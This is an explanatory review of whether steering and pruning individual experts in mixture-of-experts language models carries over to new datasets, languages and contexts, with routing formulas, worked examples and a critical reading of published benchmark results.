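# Whether steering and pruning individual experts in mixture-of-experts models carries over to new inputs

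## What are experts, and what would it mean for an intervention on them to transfer?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model whose layers contain many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a small trained component called the router scores a layer's experts and selects the few that will run. This lets a model store many parameters while using only a small fraction of them for each token. Kimi-K2, the largest model that *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) compresses, has about 1,026 billion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token.

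Experts are separate parts of the model that can be switched on or off individually, so researchers have tried controlling them directly. In expert steering, they force particular experts on or off while the model runs, for example to keep its answers closer to a supplied document or to make it refuse more harmful requests. In expert pruning, they permanently delete experts to save memory, because a server normally has to hold the whole model even though each token uses only a small part of it. Both methods require choosing which experts to change, usually by recording what the model does on one sample of text. Whether the effect holds on text with other topics, languages and instructions is an open question.

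### Inside one layer

Most language models are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention stage moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward stage processes each token separately. A "dense" model sends every token through a single feed-forward network at that stage, while a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has several such networks with a router in front.

The feed-forward stage receives the token as a vector $h$, a long list of numbers. The router multiplies $h$ by a trained matrix $W$ and gets one score per expert:

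$$z = Wh$$

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the largest $p_i$ and drops the rest, which is top-k selection. It then divides each surviving $p_i$ by the sum of the survivors, so that the weights add up to one again. The result is the gate weight $g_i$. Each selected expert processes $h$, and the layer adds up the outputs in proportion to the gate weights:

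$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected experts and $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies softmax only to the $k$ selected scores, which gives identical gate weights.

Real models differ from this in small ways. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes routers that score each expert independently with a sigmoid instead of a softmax, and routers that skip the final rescaling, so their gate weights need not add up to one.

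Many models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) calls the other experts routed experts, and cites DeepSeekMoE as an example of a model that combines the two. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) gives an example with 16 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. The router selects two of the 16, and the layer sums their weighted outputs and adds the shared expert's output. Steering and pruning act on the routed experts, so in such a model they don't directly change the shared experts' part of the computation on each token.

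The proportions vary a good deal. These are the counts per layer for some models that recur in the experiments, as Lasby and colleagues list them and as Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) do in *What We Keep of What We Forget*:

| Model | Routed experts | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 |
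| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 384 | 8 | 1 |

Each MoE layer has its own set of experts. OLMoE has 16 MoE layers and 1,024 experts in total. Expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 5 in the next, so a list of experts to steer or prune has to identify each one by both layer and number.

### One token, four experts

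Suppose a layer has four experts, the router selects two, and for some token the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Experts 1 and 2 win. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Now switch off expert 1:

| Expert | Router score | Gate weight, all present | Gate weight, expert 1 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
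| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer does not simply lose 73% of its output. Expert 2 more than doubles its weight, and expert 3, which had no part in this token before, now supplies over a third of the result. Subtracting the new output from the old one gives

$$0.73\,E_1(h) - 0.35\,E_2(h) - 0.38\,E_3(h)$$

and these coefficients add up to zero. If the three experts happened to return the same vector for this token, switching off expert 1 would cost nothing at all. If expert 1 did something that the other two can't, the cost could be large.

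If a router skips the final rescaling, as OLMoE's and DeepSeek-V2-Lite's do, there are two ways to set the weights after pruning. With the same four scores, its gate weights are 0.58 and 0.21 before pruning. After removing expert 1, an engineer can keep the weights the full router would give the remaining experts (0.21 and 0.13) or rescale them as if expert 1 had never existed (0.51 and 0.31). Two research groups can therefore delete the same expert from the same model and end up with different models. Ali and colleagues compared the two choices on four models with half the experts pruned. On all four, the choice that matched the router's training did better, by 1.7 to 4.7 points of average accuracy over nine multiple-choice tasks.

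### Two fixed interventions on a router that keeps responding

*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) steers a model by changing the router's scores for chosen experts. It chooses them by comparing how often each expert runs on two contrasting sets of prompts. The method first takes the logarithm of the softmax output, which puts layers with different score ranges on one scale. It then sets an expert's score slightly below the lowest in the layer to switch it off, or slightly above the highest to switch it on, using a small constant such as 0.01 as the margin. The router then selects its top $k$ experts from the altered scores.

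In the four-expert layer, forcing expert 1 off this way gives the same weights as before, 0.62 and 0.38. Forcing expert 4 on raises its score just above expert 1's, so the two get weights of about 0.50 each. Expert 2 drops out even though steering did not target it, because only $k$ places are available and every expert that steering brings in pushes another one out.

Pruning is blunter than steering. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) defines it as removing whole experts together with their rows of the router's matrix, which leaves the architecture unchanged and needs no retraining. The usual methods score every expert's importance on some calibration text and remove the lowest-scoring ones. Pruned experts stay removed for all later requests, whereas an operator can turn steering off for the next one.

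Both interventions use a list of experts fixed before the new input arrives, while the router still responds to that input. This matters more for transfer than how the interventions differ. In the example above, expert 3 replaced expert 1 because it had the third-highest score. For another token, the replacement might be expert 4, or expert 1 might not have been in the top two, so switching it off would change nothing at that layer. Lasby and colleagues argue in favour of pruning that it causes an error only where the router would have selected the pruned expert, and that the router keeps independent control over all the remaining experts. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) adds that disabling an expert can shift load onto the others, so even experts not on the list can end up doing different work. The effect of a fixed list therefore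 varies from token to token, and its average may differ between two kinds of text.

### What might carry over

Transfer can mean that the same selection method picks the same experts when it is run on new text. It can also mean that intervening on the original experts has the intended effect on new text. Steering is meant to change the model's behaviour, while pruning is meant to make the model smaller without stopping it from doing its job. Either intervention can also have side effects, such as changes in fluency or in skill at an unrelated task, and these may cause damage on new text even if none was visible on the text used to select the experts.

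Agreement between lists of experts is a poor guide to agreement between their effects, so whether an effect transfers has to be measured directly. Ali and colleagues removed half the routed experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and left the remaining ones to handle the inputs. When they ran one selection method on two general-purpose text collections, C4 and Zyda-2, the two lists shared 86% of their experts, but the resulting models averaged 55.4 and 59.2 over nine tasks. When they kept Zyda-2 and changed the selection method, the new list shared 87% of its experts with the earlier Zyda-2 list, and the scores differed by only about half a point on nearly the same nine tasks. The size of the gap presumably depends on which experts make up the remaining 13 or 14%.

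Fayyaz and colleagues measured transfer in their faithfulness experiment. They used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, to find experts linked to answering from a given document. They then tested the steered models on five benchmarks from other sources and used MCTest, a reading-comprehension test, to check for side effects.

"New text" can involve mild or much larger changes. The mildest is another dataset for the same task. The topic or domain can also change (from web pages to computer code, for instance), as can the language or the system prompt, which is the standing instruction an operator places before the user's words. The task format can change from picking one of four options to writing out a full answer.

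Length is another kind of context. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* counted expert use on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles separately for the prompt, for each successive stretch of 16,000 reasoning tokens, and for the answer. One of its pruned models replaces 753 experts that an existing pruning list had kept but that were rarely used on the puzzles. It keeps any expert that was used heavily on one task or in one length range. Modality is also part of the context for models that take images as well as text. In *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), changing the text side of the calibration data for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B reversed 776 of 6,144 keep-or-delete decisions, and changing the image side reversed 248.

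### Why the effect depends on the text

A short piece of algebra explains why transfer can fail even when nothing about the expert itself has changed. Take one expert and a body of text with $M$ tokens. Let $d_t$ be the size of the change in the layer's output on token $t$ when the expert goes. Wherever the router would not have selected the expert, $d_t$ is zero. If it would have selected the expert on $N$ of the tokens, then

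$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t} d_t \;=\; \frac{N}{M} \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t\,\text{using the expert}} d_t$$

The average effect of removing an expert equals the share of tokens that would have used it times the average effect on those tokens. Liu and colleagues define the damage from removing an expert as the sum of the effects on the tokens routed to it, and dividing that sum by $M$ gives this product.

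Both factors depend on the text as well as the expert. Suppose the router selects an expert on 1% of web tokens and 20% of code tokens, and each missing use does one unit of harm on either kind of text. Removing the expert then does an average of 0.01 units of harm per token on web text and 0.20 on code, which is twenty times as much. Someone who had looked only at web text could reasonably call this expert dispensable. Equal harm per use is a simplification. If each missing use did five times as much harm on web text as on code, the ratio would fall from twenty to four.

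Liu and colleagues split harm per use into two parts. The first is the lost contribution of the removed expert, which is its gate weight times its output. The second comes from rerouting, which changes the weights of the remaining experts and adds the output of a replacement. To test whether the second part can be ignored when ranking experts, they compared rankings with and without it on about half a million tokens of C4, a web-text dataset, across four models. The rankings mostly agreed on 95% or more of the experts to prune, and always on more than about 85%. This supports ignoring rerouting when ranking experts on web text, but it is weaker evidence about whether a replacement that works well on web text will also work well on other inputs.

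Both factors seem to vary with the kind of text. Liu and colleagues ranked experts separately on web text, code and mathematics, then compared the lowest-ranked experts from each. The three lists agreed much better when the score averaged over an expert's uses than when it added them up, so frequency of use accounts for a large part of the disagreement. Leaving gate weights out of the score improved agreement further, which suggests that harm per use also shifts with the text. Ali and colleagues found that school mathematics problems concentrate routing on fewer experts than general text does. On OLMoE, the least-used expert on their mathematics pruning list received about 1/28 as many tokens per million as the least-used expert on their general-text list.

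*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) demonstrates this more directly. It rewrote the output vector of a single expert associated with geography. The probability of geographic words fell by 45.8% on prompts about geography and did not change on control prompts. The model has an unusual router design, so the figure may not generalise. But the formula predicts this pattern for an expert that matters to one kind of text and hardly at all to another.

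The formula is exact for one expert and one layer's output, but only a guide beyond that. The changed output feeds into later layers, whose routers may then select different experts, and attention carries the change to tokens that never used the original expert. If the model then writes a different word, everything after it can differ too. An expert that handles very few tokens could therefore have a large effect if one of them is where an answer turns towards refusing or complying. Removing many experts at once adds another complication, because the expert that would have replaced one may also have been removed. Rescaling the remaining experts' routing weights in a model like OLMoE also changes those weights on every token, including tokens that would never have used a removed expert.

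Forcing an expert on reverses the first factor. It adds the expert to tokens for which the router would not have chosen it, so it affects the most tokens on text where the expert is normally rare. Forcing on an expert that already runs on most of the discovery prompts may cause little disruption there, but much more on text that rarely uses it.

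## Do experts keep the same role when the input changes?

An expert may matter more on code than on web text because the router selects it more often on code, or because it does a different job on code. Most research on experts' roles only counts how often the router selects each expert, without intervening, so it could easily miss a change in what an expert does. Three hypotheses about experts' roles predict different results from interventions.

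If an expert has a fixed role, such as closing brackets or handling place names, switching it off would remove the same skill on every text that requires it. We could then predict whether the effect carries over to a new text mostly by counting how often the router picks the expert there.

Alternatively, an expert's role may depend on context, so that the same expert contributes different things after different system prompts. Steering would then work on text that resembles the discovery set (the prompts used to choose the experts) but become unpredictable on less similar text, even where the expert runs just as often.

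Or a single expert may have no role of its own, because its function depends on which other experts are active. Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) pointed out in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* that stacking layers of experts ties each input to a combination of them, which exponentially increases the number of effective experts. Even in a single layer, choosing 8 experts from 64, as OLMoE's router does, allows about 4.4 billion combinations. If the combination matters, the effects of switching off individual experts won't simply add up. Switching off expert A or expert B alone might change little, while switching off both changes a great deal. Steering a fixed list of experts could also fail on any text where the router combines them with different experts.

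### Topics or words?

Early evidence suggested that the choice of expert depends more on the words in a text than on its subject. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of Mixtral-8x7B's eight experts ran on different parts of The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. At the first, middle and last layers, each expert's share was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The shares differed slightly only for a set of synthetic mathematics problems.

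Routing did follow patterns in the form of the text. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially at the first and last layers, and the word "self" in Python often did too. Neighbouring tokens also shared an expert more often than expected. In the middle layer, two consecutive tokens had the same top-ranked expert 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance.

*OpenMoE* (2024) found a stronger version of this in a model trained from scratch with 32 experts per MoE layer. In the layer it examined, subject matter and programming language had little effect on routing. Natural language had more, with both simplified and traditional Chinese going more often to experts 5 and 16, for instance. The clearest pattern was in individual tokens. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whatever word it ended, which the paper calls context-independent specialisation. Expert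 30 often received "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 seemed to specialise in mathematics and code, but its top tokens included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both.

Expert 21 shows the risk of picking experts by topic. Someone comparing maths prompts with ordinary prompts would probably label it a maths expert, but forcing it off could disturb line breaks in a poem.

*OLMoE* (2024) measured both kinds of preference in one model. Its domain score is the share of a domain's tokens for which the router selects expert $i$, and its vocabulary score is the same share for a single token $x$:

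$$\text{domain}(i, D) = \frac{N_{i,D}}{N_D} \qquad \text{vocabulary}(i, x) = \frac{N_{i,x}}{N_x}$$

In OLMoE, at least, how often an expert is used depends a good deal on the kind of document. The model selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, so even routing would send each expert 12.5% of the tokens in a domain. On arXiv papers, one expert in the first layer received nearly 100%. Routing was much more even on general web text, and Mixtral's routing stayed close to even on every domain.

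The vocabulary scores help to explain why. One expert in layer 7 specialises in terms such as "GHz" and "sq", which are common in scientific papers and rare in books. Another specialises in family words such as "daughter" and "husband", and is among the layer's three most active experts on books. These experts may respond more to a domain's vocabulary than to its subject.

Even an expert with a narrow vocabulary can depend on context. In OLMoE's later layers, routing depended more on the token the model was about to produce than on the one it had just read. The model predicts that token from all the text before it, so the whole sentence can affect whether the expert is used.

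Routing settles early in training. After 1% of OLMoE's pretraining, up to about 60% of expert selections on a fixed sample of web text already matched the finished model's. OpenMoE's token preferences hardly changed even when its developers cut the share of code in the training data from 52.25% to 20%. Both results concern stability over training time rather than across inputs.

### The same word in a different context

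A sharper test keeps the word the same and changes its meaning. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) used about 1,000 sentence pairs from the WiC dataset. The sentences in each pair share a word, which has the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. The researchers asked three models to define the word in context and counted how many experts the router selected for both sentences.

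Raw counts would be misleading because the models differ so much in size. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, selects 8 of 256 routed experts, so two random selections share $8^2/256 = 0.25$ experts on average. Mixtral-8x7B selects 2 of 8, which gives 0.5. Olson and colleagues therefore rescaled the overlap so that chance scores 0 and a complete match scores 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

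In all three models, overlap was lower when the senses differed. The t-statistics, which measure the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty, were 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1, 11.1 for Mixtral-8x22B and 7.82 for Mixtral-8x7B. The difference was largest in the intermediate layers.

This rules out routing by token identity alone, even in the Mixtral models, where averages over whole domains had shown almost no effect. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim that the effect appears with scale. DeepSeek-R1 has far more experts than the Mixtral models and a different training history, and Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. Sentences that use a word in the same sense may also share subject matter, which could explain some of the gap.

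The effect can be much larger in an unusual design. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* studies a model whose experts are far simpler than ordinary feed-forward networks, and reports that up to 86% of the selected experts change for the same token when its context changes.

The results are different when the language changes but the content stays the same. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared English with 12 other languages on FLORES-200, a collection of passages translated sentence by sentence. For each passage, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens and measured how far this average was from that of the English version. They corrected for routing becoming more concentrated in later layers.

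In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing for other languages differed most from routing for English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. Phi-3.5-MoE and GPT-OSS-20B broadly showed the same pattern, though in Phi-3.5-MoE it began only after the first two layers. OLMoE, which was trained on English, showed it for languages it partly handles, such as French and Chinese, but not for most others. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also places language-specific processing in the early and late layers, and finds that expert choice follows language families.

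In the middle layers, routing was also closer to English routing for languages the model understood better. The correlation between divergence from English and reading-comprehension accuracy ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 across OLMoE's middle layers, and from −0.40 to −0.60 in GPT-OSS. For Bambara, which all four models handle badly, routing stayed far from English throughout. So a list of experts found in English would be more likely to transfer to French than to Bambara, and more likely to transfer if it came from the middle layers.

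To test part of this, Bandarkar and colleagues identified middle-layer experts that run unusually often on English maths or medical text, then promoted them on the same kinds of task in other languages. Performance rose by 1–2% across three models and more than 15 languages. Intervening in other layers, or on experts specialised in non-English text, lowered performance. The gains are small, but they would be hard to explain if experts changed roles with each language. When the researchers compared domains instead of languages, the pattern was weaker and reversed, with expert use differing most in the middle layers, where it is most similar across languages.

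### Experts that run on everything

Some experts seem not to specialize in any domain. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities and listed the top $k$ experts. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

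The overall similarity between domains' expert lists was about 0.87 in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In a model that selects eight experts, two domains' lists therefore typically share seven or all eight. Two random lists in OLMoE would share one, for a similarity of about 0.07. Wang and colleagues call the recurring group a "standing committee". Their qualitative analysis links this group to syntax and the structure of reasoning, and links peripheral experts to domain knowledge.

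Differences in measurement may explain why OLMoE has an expert that receives nearly all arXiv tokens but uses almost the same experts for law and chemistry. Wang and colleagues recorded routing at the last token of each question, where the model is presumably about to choose an answer whatever the subject. Bandarkar and colleagues decided against using the last token because routing varies so much with part of speech, token type and position. Some experts in the standing committee may be active because the model is answering a multiple-choice question.

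*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) examines ten models of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters and reports evidence that domain-specific experts exist. The two findings are compatible if a few generalists receive most of the routing weight while a minority of specialists are active only on some inputs. Bandarkar and colleagues' counts fit this pattern. When they subtracted each expert's use on general text from its use on specialised text, the difference was near zero for most experts and large and positive for a small percentage.

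Steering methods that compare two sets of prompts will tend to skip generalist experts, because their use hardly differs between the sets. Pruning methods that score experts by use will tend to keep generalists. Both interventions are therefore most likely to affect the experts whose use depends most on the text.

### Similar vectors, similar routes

The router has no access to topics or senses as such, only to the token's vector $h$. If $w_i$ is the row of the router's matrix for expert $i$, a change of $\delta$ in the vector changes that expert's score by

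$$w_i \cdot (h + \delta) - w_i \cdot h = w_i \cdot \delta$$

The router gives nearly identical scores to tokens with nearly identical vectors, whatever the tokens mean to a reader. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues from this that routing reflects the geometry of the vectors, which may not match a human idea of a domain. It also explains that specialisation changes with depth because different layers encode different things.

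This undermines labels like "biology expert" more than it undermines the evidence that routing follows meaning. If a layer's vectors encode a word's sense, routing by geometry will follow that sense. Two image studies illustrate this. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) compared expert sets for all 19,900 pairs of 200 object classes in a vision-language model. Classes closer in meaning shared more experts, even some that don't look alike. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) trained a model on drawings without using their labels, and some cat drawings that resembled faces went to the face expert. The two models presumably routed differently because their training gave them different geometries.

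The equation also shows how a system prompt could alter a route. A new instruction adds some $\delta$, through attention, to the vectors of the tokens that follow it. In the four-expert example, expert 2 beat expert 3 for the last place by 0.5. Any $\delta$ that raises expert 3's score by more than 0.5 relative to expert 2's changes which expert runs, even though the word and its topic are the same. An average over many tokens may hide these switches, because tokens with narrow margins will switch easily while the rest will hardly switch at all.

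### Expert count and load balancing

Specialisation seems to increase with the number of experts, but comparisons between language models are weak evidence for this. Mixtral has 8 experts per layer and little specialisation, while OLMoE has 64 and much more specialisation. The difference could also come from how Mixtral was initialised. Its experts probably started as copies of one dense network, as both *OpenMoE* and *OLMoE* point out, and experts that start out identical may stay similar.

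*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) varied the number of experts directly, though in image classifiers and with an unusual layer. The layer takes a weighted sum over all its experts, with no top-$k$ cut-off. The experts' weights share factors, so thousands of experts fit in memory. The researchers set each expert's weights to zero in turn and recorded the drop in accuracy for each of 1,000 image classes. Removing a perfectly specialised expert would eliminate accuracy on one class and leave the others unchanged. On average, experts came steadily closer to this ideal as their number rose from 32 to 1,024.

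Developers also use load balancing, which penalizes a model during training for using its experts unevenly. The penalty applies to the training mixture as a whole, so an expert can still process an ordinary share of web text and nearly all arXiv text. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that applying the penalty to mostly English data produces many experts for English and few for other languages. In the last layers, the models kept sending tokens of a given non-English language to the same experts.

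Experts that are used evenly on one mix of data may not be used evenly on another. OpenMoE limits how many tokens each expert can take and drops the excess. It dropped few tokens from ordinary pretraining text but a large share from multilingual and instruction-following text. *OLMoE* found that switching off the penalty for uneven expert use during later fine-tuning left the distribution of use about the same. Wang and colleagues argue that the penalty works against a natural tendency to concentrate use in a few experts. Their evidence comes from finished models, and comparing models trained with and without the penalty would be a better test.

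### Why steady use does not prove a steady role

Suppose the router selects an expert on 10% of the tokens in both recipes and contracts. The expert might handle quantities in the recipes and clause numbers in the contracts. The selection rates could be equal even if the two jobs were unrelated, so equal rates don't show that the expert keeps the same role.

*RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that each expert covers a collection of unrelated "micro-domains", small clusters of tokens with something specific in common. DeepSeek-R1 offers a possible example. Olson and colleagues found that experts the router often selects for "Wait" and "hypothesis" while the model reasons also run on "reactor" and "microscope". A researcher who had looked only at reasoning words might have called them reasoning experts, and forcing them on could have had odd effects on a text about microscopes.

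*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives more support for naming experts' roles, provided the names are narrow. One of its OLMoE experts responds to "amine" inside words such as "glutamine" and promotes likely continuations of chemical terms. Another responds inside LaTeX formatting and promotes closing braces. These roles could well be stable, but they are much narrower than "chemistry" or "mathematics". Similarly, experts that run more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones may be responding to differences in vocabulary, length or phrasing rather than to harmfulness.

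Even on identical tokens, an expert's selection shows only that it ran, and other experts' outputs may duplicate or cancel its contribution. *Beyond Routing* (2026) found apparent duplication in a vision model with four experts. Different images activated different experts most strongly, but the experts arranged the same set of images in very similar ways, and all four separated animate from inanimate things. If their outputs are also similar, judging by the router's preferences would overstate how much the model loses when any one expert is removed.

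Together, the routing studies make a fixed role plausible for narrow jobs and doubtful for broad ones. Context clearly changes which experts run, but it is harder to tell from routing records whether it also changes what an expert contributes once it runs. The records are even less useful for testing the idea in the title of *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), that a combination of experts can have a single role even when each expert has several, because that would require switching experts off separately and then together.

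*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* notes that similarities among the inputs an expert responds to suggest what the expert does but do not show that it causes anything. For their language test, the researchers used a version of GPT-2 with 2,048 experts in each layer. They took the vector at the centre of the inputs that an expert responds to and added it to every token's vector before the layer. With some experts, the generated text turned to weather or police violence. The researchers report that they picked these examples by hand and that many other experts produced no recognisable theme, but they give no count.

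The successes are also less direct evidence about experts than they appear. The added vector changes the input to every expert in the layer, so it could push the text towards a theme even if the chosen expert contributed little. The weather and police samples all continue the same opening phrase, about the biggest issue of today's world, which either theme fits easily. The experiment doesn't test whether the same experts would turn a recipe or a computer program towards the weather.

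## Does steering learned on one dataset work on others?

Steering experiments can test transfer directly if researchers choose the experts on one dataset and measure the effect on others. Fayyaz and colleagues did this on six models with their method, SteerMoE, and published the results at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. Their main example is faithfulness to a document, which means following the document even when it is wrong. This is useful for people who want answers drawn from their own files instead of the model's memory. When Qwen3-30B-A3B was given a document stating that Google developed the iPod and asked who developed it, the model answered "Apple" before steering and "Google" afterwards.

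### The same question with and without its document

To find the experts, Fayyaz and colleagues ran each SQuAD question through the model once after its Wikipedia passage and once alone, and recorded which experts were active on the question's tokens. Those tokens are identical in both versions, so any difference in the active experts comes from the passage, not from the router sending particular words to particular experts.

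Suppose the questions contain 1,000 tokens in total. One expert runs on 300 of them when the passage is present and on 120 when it is absent. Its score, which Fayyaz and colleagues call the risk difference, is the difference between the two shares:

$$\Delta = \frac{300}{1000} - \frac{120}{1000} = 0.18$$

A positive score links the expert to answering from a document, and a negative score links it to answering from memory. The comparison may also pick up experts that respond to any text before a question, whether or not the model uses that text. Adding a version with an irrelevant passage would separate these experts from the ones linked to answering from a document.

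Subtracting the shares favours experts that run often. Suppose a rarer expert runs on five tokens with the passage and one without. Its score is only 0.004, but its odds of running are five times as high with the passage, compared with about three times for the first expert. A ranking by odds would put the rarer expert first, even though it ran only six times. Fayyaz and colleagues switched off 500 experts in Qwen3 using each ranking. On MQuAKE, one of their test sets, faithfulness rose from 81% to 97% when they ranked experts by the risk difference, but only to 82% when they used the logarithm of the odds ratio.

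To steer towards the document, SteerMoE forces on experts with high positive scores by raising their router scores just above the highest in the layer, and forces off experts with strongly negative scores by lowering their router scores just below the lowest. It does this at every token, although Fayyaz and colleagues doubt that any expert should run on every token. They therefore prefer switching experts off, which leaves the router free to choose among the rest. In Qwen3, they could force off many more experts than they could force on before fluency suffered. For faithfulness, they switch off 500 experts in this model and force none on.

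### Faithfulness on five benchmarks

The five faithfulness benchmarks test three different behaviours. In FaithEval-Counterfactual, CF-TriviaQA and MQuAKE, the text contains altered facts, and the model should answer from that text. MQuAKE's "document" is a single false sentence. In FaithEval-Unanswerable, the sentence containing the answer is missing, and the model should reply "unanswerable", as instructed. FaithEval-Inconsistent supplies several documents that disagree, and the model should point out the conflict. The passages in these last two sets come from existing question-answering datasets, including SQuAD, so they are only partly new text. MCTest, an ordinary reading-comprehension test, is the control.

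The table gives the percentage of faithful answers before and after steering, or of correct answers for MCTest:

| Model | Inconsistent | Unanswerable | Counterfactual | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |
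| GPT-OSS-20B | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |

Faithfulness rose in 25 of the 30 cases, stayed level in one and fell in four. This is good evidence that the experts found on SQuAD matter on other datasets too, but the size of the effect is much less predictable. Steering the same 500 experts raised Qwen3's score by 17 points on Inconsistent and 5 on Counterfactual. OLMoE had little room to improve on MQuAKE, where it already scored 97%, and it slipped to 94%. But a high starting score can't explain Qwen3's small gain on Counterfactual, where it started at 52%.

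Fayyaz and colleagues report "+27%" as their largest improvement in faithfulness, which matches Mixtral's result on MQuAKE. The same steering cut Mixtral's score on Unanswerable from 49% to 28%. This would look like the most successful of the six settings if tested only on MQuAKE, but the steered model fails to say "unanswerable" in 72% of the cases where it should.

Three of the four drops are on Unanswerable or Inconsistent, where the model should not take an answer from the document. SQuAD's passages always contain the answer, so some of the chosen experts may help the model extract an answer rather than judge whether there is one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3, OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE each gained 10 to 12 points on Unanswerable.

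The share of experts switched off may matter as well. Steering switches off 100 of Mixtral's 256 experts, or 39%, compared with about 15% for Phi-3.5-MoE, 8% for Qwen3 and 2% for GPT-OSS-120B. Mixtral also lost the most on the control, 7 points, while GPT-OSS-120B gained 3. Mixtral has only eight experts in a layer, so each one presumably serves more functions, and switching it off is more likely to affect something unrelated. Six models are too few to establish this, and GPT-OSS-20B lost more on the control than Phi-3.5-MoE even though a smaller share of its experts was switched off. Fayyaz and colleagues call the effect on general question answering minimal, which is fair for the first three models in the table, but the other three lost between 3 and 7 points.

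Different tasks also seem to use faithfulness experts differently. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) recorded how often inputs activated these experts in OLMoE and another small MoE model, and found that inputs from different datasets formed clearly separate clusters. When the researchers tuned the router on one dataset, the tuned models still beat the originals on tasks outside it. A tuned router may handle this variation better than a fixed list of experts because it can still choose different experts for different inputs.

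### Choosing how many experts to steer

SQuAD provides a ranking of experts but doesn't determine how many to steer. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend a grid search, which means trying many combinations of how many experts to force on and off and weighing task performance against fluency. The settings they used vary a lot:

| Model | Total experts | Forced on for faithfulness | Forced off for faithfulness | Forced on for safety |
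|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 0 | 500 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4,608 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 768 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 512 | 10 | 75 | 5 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 10 | 100 | 20 |

They don't describe using separate questions for this search. The faithfulness comparison they show uses MQuAKE, which is also one of the five test sets. Qwen3 scored 86% there with 100 experts off, 93% with 200, and 97% with either 500 or 1,000. So MQuAKE was not entirely unseen data for Qwen3's reported result with 500 experts off.

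MQuAKE also has the largest average gain across the six models, about 15 points, compared with 2.5 to 6.5 on the other four benchmarks. Tuning on test data could explain part of the difference. MQuAKE may also be easier to steer, since the model only has to accept one short sentence.

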